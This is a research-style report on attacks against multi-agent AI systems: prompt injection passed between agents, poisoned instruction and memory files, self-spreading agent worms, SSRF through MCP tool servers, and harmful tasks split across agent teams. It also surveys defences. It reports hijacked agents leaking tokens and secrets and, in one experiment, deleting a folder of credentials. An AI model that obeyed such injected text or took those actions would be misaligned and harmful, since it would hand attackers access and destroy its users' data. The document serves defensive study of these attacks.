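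An earlier Pillar case had more serious consequences but did not involve a second agent. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes an attack on the Gemini CLI repository that began with a hostile issue and an agent that sorted issues. The agent sent a token to the attacker, who used it to start a more privileged workflow and obtain a second token, which let the attacker change the main copy of the code. The more privileged workflow was an ordinary software test, so after the agent sent its token, the rest was a conventional attack with stolen credentials. In the first ADK chain, the attacker could start the privileged agent without a stolen token, because a comment that adk-bot posted in its normal way was enough.

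The ADK replica was also a somewhat harder test of the injection. Pillar had loosened the sorting agent's instructions for the full demonstration in the Gemini CLI case, to show what an attacker could do after a successful injection. In the ADK case, the injected text had to work alongside the triage agent's instructions to follow the contribution guidelines.

Pillar has a commercial reason to present the finding as a new kind of attack. In May 2026 it was promoting a product that searches companies' automated workflows for vulnerable agents, and it says its own scanning tools flagged the workflows in both cases. But evidence for the underlying weakness also comes from other sources. The workflow files were public, The Hacker News describes the same gate and bot account, and Google's reason for deleting the newer workflows matches Pillar's report.

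## Shared files and connected tools as ways in

In Google's repository, one agent could start another by posting a comment. Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. One agent may write to a file that another loads hours later, or an attacker may use an agent's tool to reach a part of the network closed to outsiders. A company that screens only the messages between its agents will miss both.

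### One coding assistant changes another's settings

Programmers often run two coding agents on the same project, for example to have one review the other's code. Each agent loads its settings from ordinary files. Some of these files list the commands the agent may run without asking, or the MCP servers it should start. Others, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, contain guidance the agent follows in all its work.

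Johann Rehberger's demonstration of September 2025, published on Embrace The Red, used GitHub Copilot and Claude Code:

1. Copilot reads content containing a hidden instruction, which hijacks it.
2. Copilot adds a malicious server to the file where Claude Code keeps its list of MCP servers. It can also add instructions to CLAUDE.md.
3. The next time the developer uses Claude Code, it loads the changed settings and runs the attacker's code.

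Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings in return. This works even if neither agent is weaker than the other. Rehberger had earlier shown that Copilot could turn off its own approval requests, but the later fixes only stopped an agent from changing its own settings.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, did not consider the report severe enough for an immediate fix, but told Rehberger it might improve its protections. The behavior looks minor when judged as a flaw in Copilot alone, because coding agents are supposed to create and edit files, and the damage occurs later, in another company's product. Rehberger gives no success rate, but Kaplan (2026) tested the technique independently in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* and found that it still worked, even though agents had become better at protecting their own settings.

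Criminals have apparently begun to target instruction files too. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the security company Forever Security found a hostile AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like engineering notes but told any agent that read it to install a malicious package and send out session tokens. The company says it intervened before the attack did meaningful damage. It couldn't establish how the file got there, but suspects a compromised website, since browsers can save some types of file without a click. It is not known whether another agent wrote the file, so the case is not evidence of agent pivoting. But the researchers reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code, so an attacker who can put a file in a folder that an agent reads may not need to hijack another agent first.

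### Stages that trust each other's files

A similar problem can occur within one automated job. Elad Meged of Novee Security, an automated security testing company, examined the coding agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run on their own repositories. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes his findings.

For OpenAI's Codex, the weakness was in workflows whose stages share a workspace, a folder that each stage can read and change. Each stage accepted what the previous stage wrote there as trusted context. Codex runs in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) with a list of protected paths, but such a list covers only the files that whoever wrote it expected an attacker to target. The article does not describe what Meged gained from this weakness, so this case is weaker evidence than his attack on Anthropic's workflow, which revealed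 secrets.

In the attack on Anthropic, a pull request contained what looked like a bug report with a few commands. The program around the model approved the commands because they seemed safe, and the workflow by default posted their output in the public discussion. Each decision was reasonable by itself. Anthropic fixed each vulnerability that Meged reported, but he learned from each fix where to look next. By the last round, he was recovering secrets without writing a file or contacting an outside server.

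Meged recommends checking content again when an agent or program uses it, because an earlier approval may have assumed a different use. The next stage of a Codex workflow would then have to treat the workspace as possibly hostile, even though the previous stage was part of the same job.

### Why checks on messages miss a delayed attack

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe the delayed attack as a sequence of three events:

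W(f, t₁) ≺ R(f, t₂) ≺ A(t₃)

An agent writes attacker-influenced text to a file. A program later loads that file into a model's context, and the model then takes a high-risk action, such as running a command or sending a message to another agent. Zha and Wang call the file a persistent carrier, and it can be a memory file, a task list, a saved summary or a shared log.

A guardrail can detect little at any of these times. When the agent writes the file, the text may look like a harmless note, and its effect depends on which agent will read it and what tools that agent has. When the program loads the file, there is no incoming message to screen. When the agent acts, the user's latest request may be innocent. Permission checks don't help much either, because the agent is allowed to write the file, read it and use the tool. The instruction buried in the broadband company's customer file would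 get through this way.

A study in IEEE Access examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, says that two of the four types could look harmless for almost the whole task. One type planted an instruction that took effect only later, and another changed the agent's memory a little at a time. The researchers constructed the attacks themselves, so the number doesn't measure how common such attacks are. The same report describes a Unit 42 test in which hostile text altered an Amazon Bedrock agent's summary of a session and so carried over into later sessions.

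### Instructions that copy themselves

Zha and Wang also built a worm, an attack that copies itself from one victim to the next. They tested it on three open-source agent frameworks, which they don't name because the developers were still working on fixes. They first wrote a program that searches a framework's source code for files that end up in a model's context. It found 31 such files. Five went into the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, and 26 went into the user prompt, which normally holds the current request.

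Many of these agents wake up at set intervals and check a task list for work. The attacker posts a message in a chat channel that an agent follows, and the agent saves a version of it in its task list. When the agent next wakes up, it reads the list and posts the instruction to the channel, where another agent picks it up. The worm infected a chain of three agents in each framework, and a chain that crossed frameworks, without anyone having to act after the first message. In another test, an agent that could only handle files and messages got a more privileged agent to use its tools to carry out the attacker's actions.

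The researchers then restricted the agents' permissions in one framework:

| Permissions | Instruction survives in a file | Instruction spreads to other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Yes |
| No messaging | Yes | No |
| No file writing | No | Yes |
| Minimal | No | No |

The minimal setting also prevented the agents from doing their normal work. Turning off messaging stopped the worm because it spread through chat channels, but doing so would probably not protect agents that share a folder, since Rehberger's two coding assistants never exchanged a message.

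Zha and Wang conclude that reading is more dangerous than writing for these agents, because hostile text that a model reads can change its later decisions. This usefully corrects the habit of treating read access as harmless. But their table shows that the instruction didn't survive when the agents couldn't write files, so a delayed attack needs both read and write access.

The paper's measurements are limited. It reports 100% success for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but doesn't give the number of trials. It describes success as "high" for carriers in the user prompt and "lower" for those in the system prompt, without figures. The researchers infer from the two models that the weakness lies mainly in the frameworks' design rather than in any particular model, but two small, older models are too few to support this.

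Researchers from Anthropic and EPFL, a Swiss university, found larger differences between models. Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026) reports their experiments, in which each agent had its own sandbox but kept two files between sessions. A program loaded both files into the system prompt every time. Of the attempts to pass an instruction on, 88% went through one of these files, SOUL.md, and 55% of those attempts infected the next agent.

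In a simulated chain of agents, GPT-5.4 was as vulnerable as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the instruction in its own SOUL.md, deleted it and warned the agent it was dealing with. Agents with an empty SOUL.md were the easiest to infect, and agents with a queue of coding work passed the instruction on less often.

The harmful action could again look like ordinary work. In one run, an instruction convinced Haiku 4.5 that a previous user had left a mess on a shared machine, and the agent deleted a folder containing login credentials and programming projects. The researchers also passed four such practical instructions through 20 agents in a row and deleted every file except SOUL.md at each step. All four reached the last agent, and some changed along the way into versions that spread better than the originals.

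One paragraph in the system prompt warning about such instructions almost completely stopped the spread. The researchers spent 15 rounds rewriting the attack to get past the warning on Haiku 4.5, and none of more than 150 versions infected more than one agent in the chain. This is better evidence than a test with fixed attack texts, but it covers only one model. A single infected agent can also still delete files.

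### Tracking where a file's contents came from

Zha and Wang propose a defence enforced by ordinary code, so it doesn't depend on a model recognizing an attack. The program labels a file as tainted if its contents came from outside or from a model that had read outside text. It won't load a tainted file into the context of any agent that can still take high-risk actions. If an agent has to read something from outside, such as an email, the program then removes that agent's high-risk abilities. The defence also locks important settings files and prevents free-form summaries from becoming trusted memory.

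The paper includes a proof that no worm can complete the three-event sequence under these rules. If the hostile text comes back through a file, the program refuses to load it. If it comes straight from outside, the agent can read it but can no longer act on it in a risky way. The proof assumes that the program detects every such read and never loses a label, including when one agent copies text from another. Those assumptions would be hard to meet in practice.

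The rules could also be too strict for some jobs. The broadband company's document reader reads strangers' files and adds summaries to customer records, which the paper defines as a high-risk action. The company would need a separate program to clear the text first, perhaps by accepting only an address or an amount in a fixed format. Zha and Wang report that their defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated and didn't disrupt legitimate work, but they tested it on only one framework and give no figures for completed tasks.

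### How a tool server can reach internal addresses

An MCP server, or tool server, is a program that offers tools to agents and carries out their requests. Some tools fetch any web address the model supplies, and the request comes from the computer running the tool server. If that computer is inside a company's network, the request may reach databases and administration pages that are inaccessible from the internet. If it is a rented cloud computer, the request may also reach an internal service that supplies programs with cloud credentials.

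An attacker who can influence what the agent reads may get the model to pass one of these internal addresses to the tool. The tool server then sends the request and may return the response to the agent. This attack, called server-side request forgery (SSRF), is another case of a confused deputy and was a familiar problem in websites long before language models.

A tool server that blocks a list of forbidden addresses can still be made to contact one. A permitted public address can redirect the request to an internal address, and an attacker who owns a domain name can change where it points after the server checks it but before it connects. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, recommends checking the actual destination when the server connects and repeating the check for every redirect. The operating system should also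 limit which addresses the tool server can contact, in case the tool's own check fails.

The author, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, submitted this draft to the body that develops internet standards, which has not endorsed it. News reports in October 2026 linked his work to flaws at Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, France's interministerial digital directorate and the US federal government. Google's and Rapid7's flaws have published severity scores, on a standard scale that runs to 10:

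| Product | Severity | Versions affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases | 8.0 | 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 | Checks on destination addresses; unsafe base address refused at startup |
| Rapid7's Bulk Export MCP | 2.7 | 0.2.5 to 0.6.1 | Corrected in September 2026 |

Google's toolbox connects agents to databases and other services. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), a copy of the vulnerability record that Google issued on July 31, explains that the toolbox followed any redirect without checking where it led. An attacker could use a specially written path to send the toolbox to an internal address. Google's fix added a list of permitted address ranges and lists of blocked ones, according to *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. The toolbox now also rejects an unsafe base address when it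 starts, rather than at the first request. Mohiuddin praised the fix and said that most MCP servers lacked this protection.

The published breakdown of the 8.0 score rates the possible damage to the toolbox itself as high and the damage to other systems as none, which is odd for a flaw whose main danger is that it reaches other systems. OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026) covers a separate flaw in the same toolbox, in a tool for fetching healthcare data. That tool also accepted an unchecked address and could leak credentials. This second flaw has a score of 8.4, and its breakdown rates the damage to other systems as high.

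Much less is public about the Rapid7 flaw. The vulnerability tracker stack.watch dates it September 25 and places it in the product's export-status function. The flaw's low score is a reason not to treat all the cases in the news reports as equally serious.

### Is protocol pivoting just prompt injection?

Mohiuddin's draft describes a typical sequence for protocol pivoting, his name for attacks that cross from one agent protocol to another. Hostile text leads an agent to use an MCP tool on an internal service. The agent then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust. Finally, the second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity. The draft calls this an area for further analysis and reports no test of the full sequence.

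The Developpez.com article says that in every case an attacker could have used an agent inside the organization to pass malicious instructions to other agents. Google's vulnerability record describes only a tool server that contacts the wrong address, and it mentions no second agent or protocol. The flaw could be one step in a protocol pivot, but the record does not show that anyone carried out the other steps.

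Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec, who has also researched attacks on MCP, disagrees that this is a new class of attack. He considers it essentially a form of prompt injection, according to another iXBT report, *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. He is right about how the attack usually begins, since Mohiuddin's sequence would stop at the first agent if no text could mislead it.

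The name matters mainly because it affects who tries to fix the problem. A company that files the attack under prompt injection may buy a better guardrail or move to a more resistant model. "Protocol pivoting" draws attention to the connection between MCP and A2A, where each protocol may have its own team and nobody checks whether a request arriving through one should be allowed to use the other. Google's fix was to check addresses, which neither name would have suggested. According to Google's record, an attacker could also supply the harmful path directly, without injecting a prompt. Security teams would do better to record each weakness separately than to settle on one label for the whole attack.

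### What belongs to the system

To protect a multi-agent system, a company has to secure every component whose contents can influence an agent or that acts on an agent's request. These components are the agents, their tools, the tool servers and the shared stores. In its May 2026 guidance on MCP, the US National Security Agency similarly warned that companies cannot fix these risks at isolated endpoints and must address them across the whole MCP environment, as reported by Jamison (2026) in *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments*.

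Tools and tool servers need separate entries on the list. One of Google's flaws was in the toolbox's general web-request code, so a review of each tool's stated purpose could have missed it. The other was in a single healthcare tool, so a review of the shared code could have missed it.

An attacker may also be able to use a tool server without going through an agent. The MCP server for Grafana, a widely used monitoring product, accepted made-up session numbers as long as they had the right format. According to SC Media's *Grafana fixes critical SSRF flaw affecting Grafana MCP servers*, Pillar Security pointed out that an outsider could combine this with an SSRF flaw to retrieve information from the internal network. Protecting the agent would not have prevented this, because the attacker would never have contacted it. Grafana added optional protection with access tokens.

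According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the security vendor Ox Security found that many MCP tool servers ran on infrastructure controlled by their publishers, so nobody else could verify the code. Of the servers Ox had flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile instructions in a tool's description). A company that cannot inspect a server can still put it on the list and limit what its agents send there.

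## Testing the whole system instead of each agent

Testing every agent, tool and shared store separately finds an agent that readily obeys hostile text, but it can miss an attack that works only when several agents each handle part of it. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (ICML 2026), Hagag, Anderson and colleagues gave the same harmful requests to a single agent and to teams of agents running on the same model.

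### The same model in thirteen arrangements

The attacker in this study is the user, who types a harmful request. The researchers adapted three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). BrowserART has 100 harmful requests for an agent that controls a web browser, and RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for harmful software. OS-Harm has 44 requests for an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The researchers kept the requests and scoring rules the same and changed only how the agents were arranged.

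The simplest of the 13 arrangements was one agent with all the tools. The other 12 differed in these ways:

- An orchestrator gave the work either to one executor or to two, three or four specialists, each with some of the tools. In the browser tests with four specialists, one opened pages, one filled in forms, one scrolled and one clicked.
- Specialists communicated through the orchestrator (a star), in a fixed order (a chain) or directly with one another (a mesh).
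- Agents kept their memory private, could also see their own earlier reasoning, or could see the whole team's history.

Each run ended in one of four outcomes. The system refused at the planning stage, an agent refused after receiving its part of the work, the system took at least one harmful action without finishing, or it completed the harmful task. The table shows how often teams running on GPT-4o completed it:

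| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor (simplest version) | 5% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Star with two specialists | 38% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Star with four specialists | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The increases from 10% to 38% in the browser tests and from 9.4% to 42.5% in the code tests are much too large to be chance. The drop from 10% to 5% with a single executor could easily be chance. The desktop figures are even weaker evidence, since 4.5% is two requests out of 44 and 15.9% is seven. Across the three benchmarks, GPT-4o completed more harmful tasks in a team than alone in 27 of 36 comparisons.

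Refusals at the planning stage fell from 75% to 40% with two browser specialists. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the orchestrator divides the request without checking whether it is safe, and that each specialist receives a small, harmless-looking instruction, so no agent assesses the whole task.

At the broadband company, a fraudster might ask to take over a neighbor's account. A good model would probably refuse if it saw the whole plan. But an orchestrator could divide the plan into looking up the account, changing the delivery address and sending out a replacement router, all routine tasks for the company. The earlier cases mostly began with an agent that was exposed to strangers or lacked a check. Here the weakness comes from dividing the task, so it can exist even when every agent runs on the same model and there is no weaker one to replace.

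Ordinary quality tests would not reveal the problem either. Teams of browser specialists completed 95% to 98% of the 42 legitimate tasks, compared with 93% for the single agent. That is a difference of only one or two tasks, but a developer looking at these scores would have no reason to avoid the riskier design.

### Newer models and partial harm

The researchers repeated the browser tests on five other models. Splitting the work between two specialists raised the rate of harmful completions from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL, from 27% to 42% for Llama 70B, and from 1% to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5.4's rate never exceeded 3% in the browser tests and stayed at or near zero in the code tests.

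A company that counts only completed attacks, however, could miss most of the harm that a multi-agent setup adds. When an orchestrator gave GPT-5.4 a detailed browser plan to carry out in one go, the model completed only 3% of the harmful tasks but took some harmful action in another 25%. As a single agent, it completed none and took harmful actions in 3%.

GPT-5.4 did worse on the desktop. It completed five of the harmful tasks (11.4%) alone and seven (15.9%) in two of the arrangements with one executor. Of the 12 team arrangements, four had a higher rate than the single agent, four had the same rate and four had a lower one. The paper treats the increase from five tasks to seven as evidence that delegation can weaken even a strong model, but the results as a whole give little reason to think that dividing the work was the cause. They do show that GPT-5.4 sometimes obeys a malicious user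 on a desktop.

GPT-5.4's good browser results also don't extend to attacks hidden in web pages. Malla and Siby's fake login page fooled the model far more often when it ran as a team of agents than as a single agent. Hagag and colleagues did not test indirect prompt injection, poisoned memory or an agent that an attacker already controls. They also left out guardrails and monitoring agents, which might have stopped some of the harmful requests.

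### No settled explanation

With GPT-4o, two specialists were more dangerous than four in both the browser and code tests, so splitting a task into smaller pieces doesn't fully explain the danger. It may also depend on how the tools are divided. For example, several of the coding specialists could run Python, while each of the four browser specialists had a separate kind of action.

The communication pattern had no consistent effect either. Of the three patterns, the star was the riskiest in the browser tests and the least risky in the code and desktop tests. The coding chain passed work from design to programming, review and testing, and refused only 8.1% of harmful requests at the planning stage. The researchers think this order resembles normal software development, so a harmful request looks like a legitimate specification by the time it reaches the later agents. Mesh agents could see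 the whole goal, which may explain why they refused most browser requests. But a mesh completed more harmful desktop tasks than a single agent.

Letting agents see more of one another's work didn't reliably help. With fully shared memory, harmful completions in the code tests fell from 20.6% to 15% in a mesh but rose from 17.5% to 23.8% in a star.

In their summary of the paper, Hagag and colleagues write that they expected the effects to go in the same direction across environments and still cannot fully explain why they didn't. They recommend testing each system in the setting where a company will use it. This is reasonable advice given such mixed results, but it also means their percentages cannot predict the risk in another company's system.

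Language models scored the runs, and two researchers checked the cases flagged as possible errors. The team also checked 10% of the remaining logs and corrected the discrepancies it found in 7% of that sample. Errors may remain in the logs nobody checked, so differences of a few points deserve little weight.

### Following an instruction through a relay

A final success rate doesn't show which agent stopped an attack. If a hostile instruction on a web page has no effect on the last agent in a relay, an earlier agent may have left it out of its summary, or the last agent may have received it and refused. A company needs to know which happened before it replaces the earlier agent with a cheaper model, because the new model could pass the instruction on.

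Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, made this visible by putting a unique random code in each injected instruction. In the relay test, the first agent opened a hostile web page and wrote a summary to shared memory. The second agent read the summary and emailed a report. The injected instruction asked for another report, addressed to the attacker. A logging program searched every tool call for the code, so Wang could see how far it had traveled:

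| Model used for both agents | Runs | First agent saw the code | Code entered shared memory | Second agent read it | Code went to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model received the code, and whenever the code entered memory, it reached the attacker. The failed attacks all failed when the first agent wrote its summary. The code never entered memory in the 40 runs with the two Claude models, but 40 runs are too few to rule out a true rate of several percent.

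In a later version of the paper, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe relays that mixed different models and started from a hostile PDF. When Haiku wrote the summary, the code never entered memory. When GPT-4o-mini wrote it and Haiku read it, Haiku sent the code to the attacker in two of three runs. When GPT-4o-mini was the second agent, it sent the code in none of three runs after reading notes written by GPT-4o-mini, but in all three after reading notes written by DeepSeek. Wang and Zhang suggest that DeepSeek may have copied the instruction word for word while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it.

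Three runs per combination are far too few to establish these rates, as Wang and Zhang acknowledge. But the results are a good reason to test a model in the position it will have, with notes from the model that will come before it. A company that tested Haiku only as the summary writer might wrongly conclude that it would also be safe as the agent that sends the email.

Whether a model obeyed an instruction also depended on how the instruction reached it. DeepSeek obeyed none of the 24 instructions in stored notes but all eight that arrived in the result of a tool such as a web search. GPT-4o-mini obeyed all 28 instructions in the stored-note, tool-result and relay tests, but none of the 28 that first told it to obtain higher permissions. Its average across these tests was 50%, but its rate on each route was either 0% or 100%.

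Wang also tested some simple defences on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, including a filter on what agents write to memory, a detector that checks outgoing queries, and markings around text from tools. None of them, even in combination, stopped the attacks that arrived through tool results or the web relay. Wang attributes this to each defence monitoring a different channel from the one the attack used. That fits the detector, which never examined incoming text, but it doesn't explain why the memory filter failed in the web relay, where the first agent had to write to memory. The same filter stopped every attack in the small PDF tests.

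The random code is an imperfect marker because it can survive even if the instruction around it changes. An agent could also drop the code but keep the harmful request in other words, and the program would count the attack as stopped. If an agent quoted the code while refusing the request, the program could count the attack as successful. Wang and Zhang report checking all 22 successful text attacks by hand and finding no such refusals, but the published counts add up to 49 successes. The tests also used only one kind of office task and undisguised instructions, so they may understate what a determined attacker could do.

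### Inherited, amplified or created by combination

Finding the agent that passed on an instruction still doesn't prove that the handoff caused the harm. An attacker might have achieved the same result without it. The link-cutting test described earlier can settle this, and Yang and colleagues use it to distinguish three kinds of failure:

- An inherited failure remains largely unchanged without the link, because it comes from a weakness in one agent.
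- An amplified failure can still happen without the link, but the link makes it more likely, more widespread, longer lasting or more damaging.
- A failure created by combination disappears when the link is gone.

For example, the broadband company could run each of these attacks 100 times with a link in place and 100 times without it. The numbers are invented:

| Attack | Link removed | Successes with the link | Successes without it | Kind of failure |
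|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile upload makes the document reader open another customer's file | Document reader to orchestrator | 10 | 10 | Inherited |
| An attacker seeks a refund through the complaints mailbox and a forgotten test address for the records agent | Ticket sorter to orchestrator | 19 | 5 | Amplified |
| An attacker seeks a refund through the complaints mailbox only | Ticket sorter to orchestrator | 15 | 0 | Created by combination |

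The document reader needs narrower file access, because a better handoff wouldn't fix the reader's own weakness. For the refund through the complaints mailbox, the company could stop the orchestrator from treating a complaint as an approved payment. If the test address is also open, the company has to both fix the handoff and close the address. So the same refund attack can be amplified or created by combination, depending on what else the attacker can reach.

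Removing a link can also break the system and make an attack fail for the wrong reason, much as GPT-5.2's confusion about its tools did in Malla and Siby's experiments. To avoid this, the company could replace the ticket sorter's recommendation with a harmless one in the same format, then check that the system still handles genuine complaints.

Another comparison gives all the work to a single agent, as Hagag and colleagues did. By that measure, most of the harmful browser tasks that GPT-4o completed with two specialists count as an amplified failure, because the single agent also completed some harmful tasks. But moving from a team to one agent changes the tools, instructions and context at once, so the comparison can't show which handoff caused the failure. Removing one link at a time locates the cause more precisely.

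Neither comparison suits every risk. Yang and colleagues describe a separate kind of failure that can occur only between agents, such as secret cooperation among agents that are supposed to vote independently. Disconnecting the agents would remove the behavior being tested, so a tester would have to keep the group and vary how its members communicate.

Few security tests make the comparisons needed to tell these failures apart. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate multi-agent security. Of the 21 that studied failures a single agent might also have, only six tested a single agent for comparison. The other 15 may still report real attacks, but their results cannot show whether using several agents made the attacks worse.

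### What a test of agent pivoting should measure

Hagag and colleagues tested harmful requests from users, and Wang tracked instructions through fixed relays. Neither study tested agent pivoting, in which an attacker who is blocked at one agent tries another. A test of pivoting could combine their methods and let the attacker switch agents.

The company would begin by choosing a harmful result that it can verify, such as a payment to the wrong person or the release of another customer's file. The payment records or file logs should decide whether the attack succeeded, because an agent's final answer may look normal after the harm is done. The company would then:

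1. List every place where an attacker can introduce text or contact an agent, including uploads, mailboxes, shared notes and tool results.
2. Attack from each entry point separately, with the same budget of attempts, and report the success rate for each.
3. Start again at the best-protected entry point. When the system blocks an attempt, let one group of attackers keep trying there and let another group switch to any other entry point, with the same number of attempts left.
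4. Record how far each attack travels, then repeat the successful ones with individual links removed.

The main result would be the difference between the groups in the third step. Under the rates and reach assumed in the earlier probability model, ten more attempts at the chat agent would lead to something valuable about 2% of the time. Ten attempts at the ticket sorter would do so about 80% of the time if the orchestrator follows half of the sorter's recommendations. A real test would replace these assumptions with measurements. If switching agents gives little advantage, the attacker has less reason to look for a weaker one, although both groups could still have a high success rate.

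The company should not reset the system after the first block. A good system might use that block to warn its other agents or stop the attacker's account everywhere, and the test should give it credit for that. Earlier attempts may also leave hostile text in shared files. The test should include later, ordinary tasks in which agents read those files, or it will miss an instruction that takes effect after three weeks.

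Attackers should be able to change their approach after a failure, as in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The company also has to include legitimate tasks in the test, because a system that blocks every refund would get a perfect security score.

Such a test could be expensive because it needs many runs. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 36% chance of never succeeding in 50 independent runs. Testing four entry points against three harmful results, with 100 runs for each combination, would take 1,200 runs, not counting any with links removed. A small company could start with its most damaging result and remove only the links that successful attacks used. It should still test agents separately, which is a cheaper way to find inherited failures.

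Some of the necessary software already exists in *Orbit*, an early version of a framework for testing multi-agent systems that grew out of Hagag and colleagues' work. Testers can change the agents' models, roles and connections, and test against threats that include prompt injection and compromised agents. *Orbit* also includes monitors and other defences that the ICML study left out. Its announcement does not cover attackers who switch targets after being blocked, so a company would probably have to build that part itself.

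## Giving every agent and tool the same protections

A company that tests its system for agent pivoting will probably find several routes to the same harm. It can close them one at a time, or it can require the same minimum checks for every agent and tool, whoever calls it. A request from the company's own orchestrator would then get the same treatment as one from a stranger. At the broadband company, the records agent would no longer be exempt from screening just because no customer talks to it.

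Seven layers of protection come up repeatedly in guidance from the AI industry:

| Layer | The same for everyone | Set for each agent or tool |
|---|---|---|
| Input screening | A program checks all text before a model reads it, including documents, tool results and messages from other agents | How suspicious a text must look before the program blocks it |
| Tool permission checks | Program code compares every tool call with the caller's list of permitted actions | The list |
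| Isolation | Each agent and tool server runs in its own sandbox | Which files the sandbox contains |
| Network limits | Outgoing connections fail unless the address is on a list | The list |
| Secret storage | Passwords and access tokens stay in a separate store that models cannot read | Which short-lived tokens a tool can obtain |
| Output screening | A program checks replies and messages for private data before they leave | Who may receive which data |
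| Logging | The system records every call, its origin and the decision on it | Which events trigger an alert |

Under a uniform minimum, every agent goes through the same checks but has only the permissions it needs, as least privilege requires. If every agent had the records agent's permissions, a hijacked ticket sorter could pay refunds itself. Instead, the same program checks refund calls from both agents and rejects the ticket sorter's, because refunds are not on that agent's list of permitted actions.

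Input and output screening depend on recognizing harmful text, so an attacker may get past them with different wording. Ordinary program code outside the model enforces permission checks, isolation, network limits and secret storage, so nothing the model writes can override them. Logging lets the company connect attempts on different agents, but it doesn't prevent attacks by itself.

### Why one open route matters

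Yang and colleagues make the main argument for protecting every agent and tool, which is that protecting one agent or filtering one message is not enough if an attacker can produce the same effect by another route.

Suppose three independent routes lead to a fraudulent refund, and an attack on each works 20% of the time. An attacker who tries all three succeeds 48.8% of the time. If the company puts a filter that stops 90% of attacks on two of the routes, the attacker still succeeds 23.2% of the time, mostly through the unfiltered one. With the filter on all three, the attacker succeeds 5.9% of the time.

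This argument supports closing every route, which isn't quite the same as giving every agent the same checks. The company may not know all the routes. If there is a fourth, such as a forgotten test address, filters on the other three leave the attacker a 24.7% chance of success. An equally good check on the refund tool itself would cover all four routes and reduce the chance to 7.8%. A uniform minimum is therefore most valuable at the tools, where different routes to the same harm meet.

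Yang and colleagues also describe an alternative approach, concentrating protection where it matters most. MESA, for example, ranks the connections between agents by their importance to security so that a company can strengthen the most important ones first. They note that there is little evidence yet on whether such rankings carry over to other tasks, models or attacks. A company can combine the two approaches by setting a modest minimum of protection everywhere and adding stronger checks around refunds and customer files.

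### Parallax: one validator for every agent

The independent researcher Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, describes a design that comes close to a uniform minimum. The working version, OpenParallax, is a personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer. It separates the agent, which can only propose actions, from a second program called the engine, which carries them out. Fokou assumes that an attacker may already control the agent, so every proposal goes through a validator inside the engine:

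1. Built-in code rejects any attempt to tamper with the validator's own files.
2. Fixed rules allow the action, reject it or send it on for further checks, depending on its type and target.
3. A pattern matcher with 37 rules and a small trained classifier examine the action. Either can block it.
4. A separate language model judges the doubtful cases. It sees only the proposed action and none of the agent's conversation, which gives an attacker less opportunity to influence it.
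5. The user decides the cases that remain. If nobody answers within five minutes, the engine treats that as a refusal.

If any step crashes or times out, the engine blocks the action. It also labels sensitive data so it can stop an agent from reading a password file and then sending the contents to a website. It saves a copy of a file before deleting or overwriting it.

The main agent can delegate work to child agents. Each child runs in its own sandbox, and its tool calls go through the same validator as the main agent's. The checks are not relaxed because the main agent delegated the work. A child can't start further agents, read the main agent's memory or contact other children. Each child receives a fixed set of tools when it starts, which can differ from other children's, and it can't load more.

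A compromise can still spread between agents in this design, although Fokou claims it cannot. A child returns its result to the main agent as text, and the validator checks only actions. A hijacked child could therefore report a false error, as the web agent did in the experiments by Triedman and colleagues, and lead the main agent to propose a harmful action. The validator could still block that action, but the main agent would already be following the attacker's instructions.

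The relayed refund at the broadband company shows why that matters. The records agent is allowed to pay refunds, so the call would pass a simple permission check. The language model in the fourth step would have no information about the complaint that led to the refund, so the refund would look like any other. Fokou acknowledges this limitation and recommends that a person approve external actions that can't be undone.

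### How Fokou tested it

The main test had no live agent. Fokou fed 280 harmful tool calls and 50 legitimate ones straight into the validator, as if an attacker had taken complete control of the agent:

| Setting | Harmful actions blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 |

In the default setting, seven types of action, including writing files and sending email, skip the classifier and go to the language model, because the classifier often mistook ordinary ones for attacks. The validator stopped all 25 multi-agent attacks in both settings.

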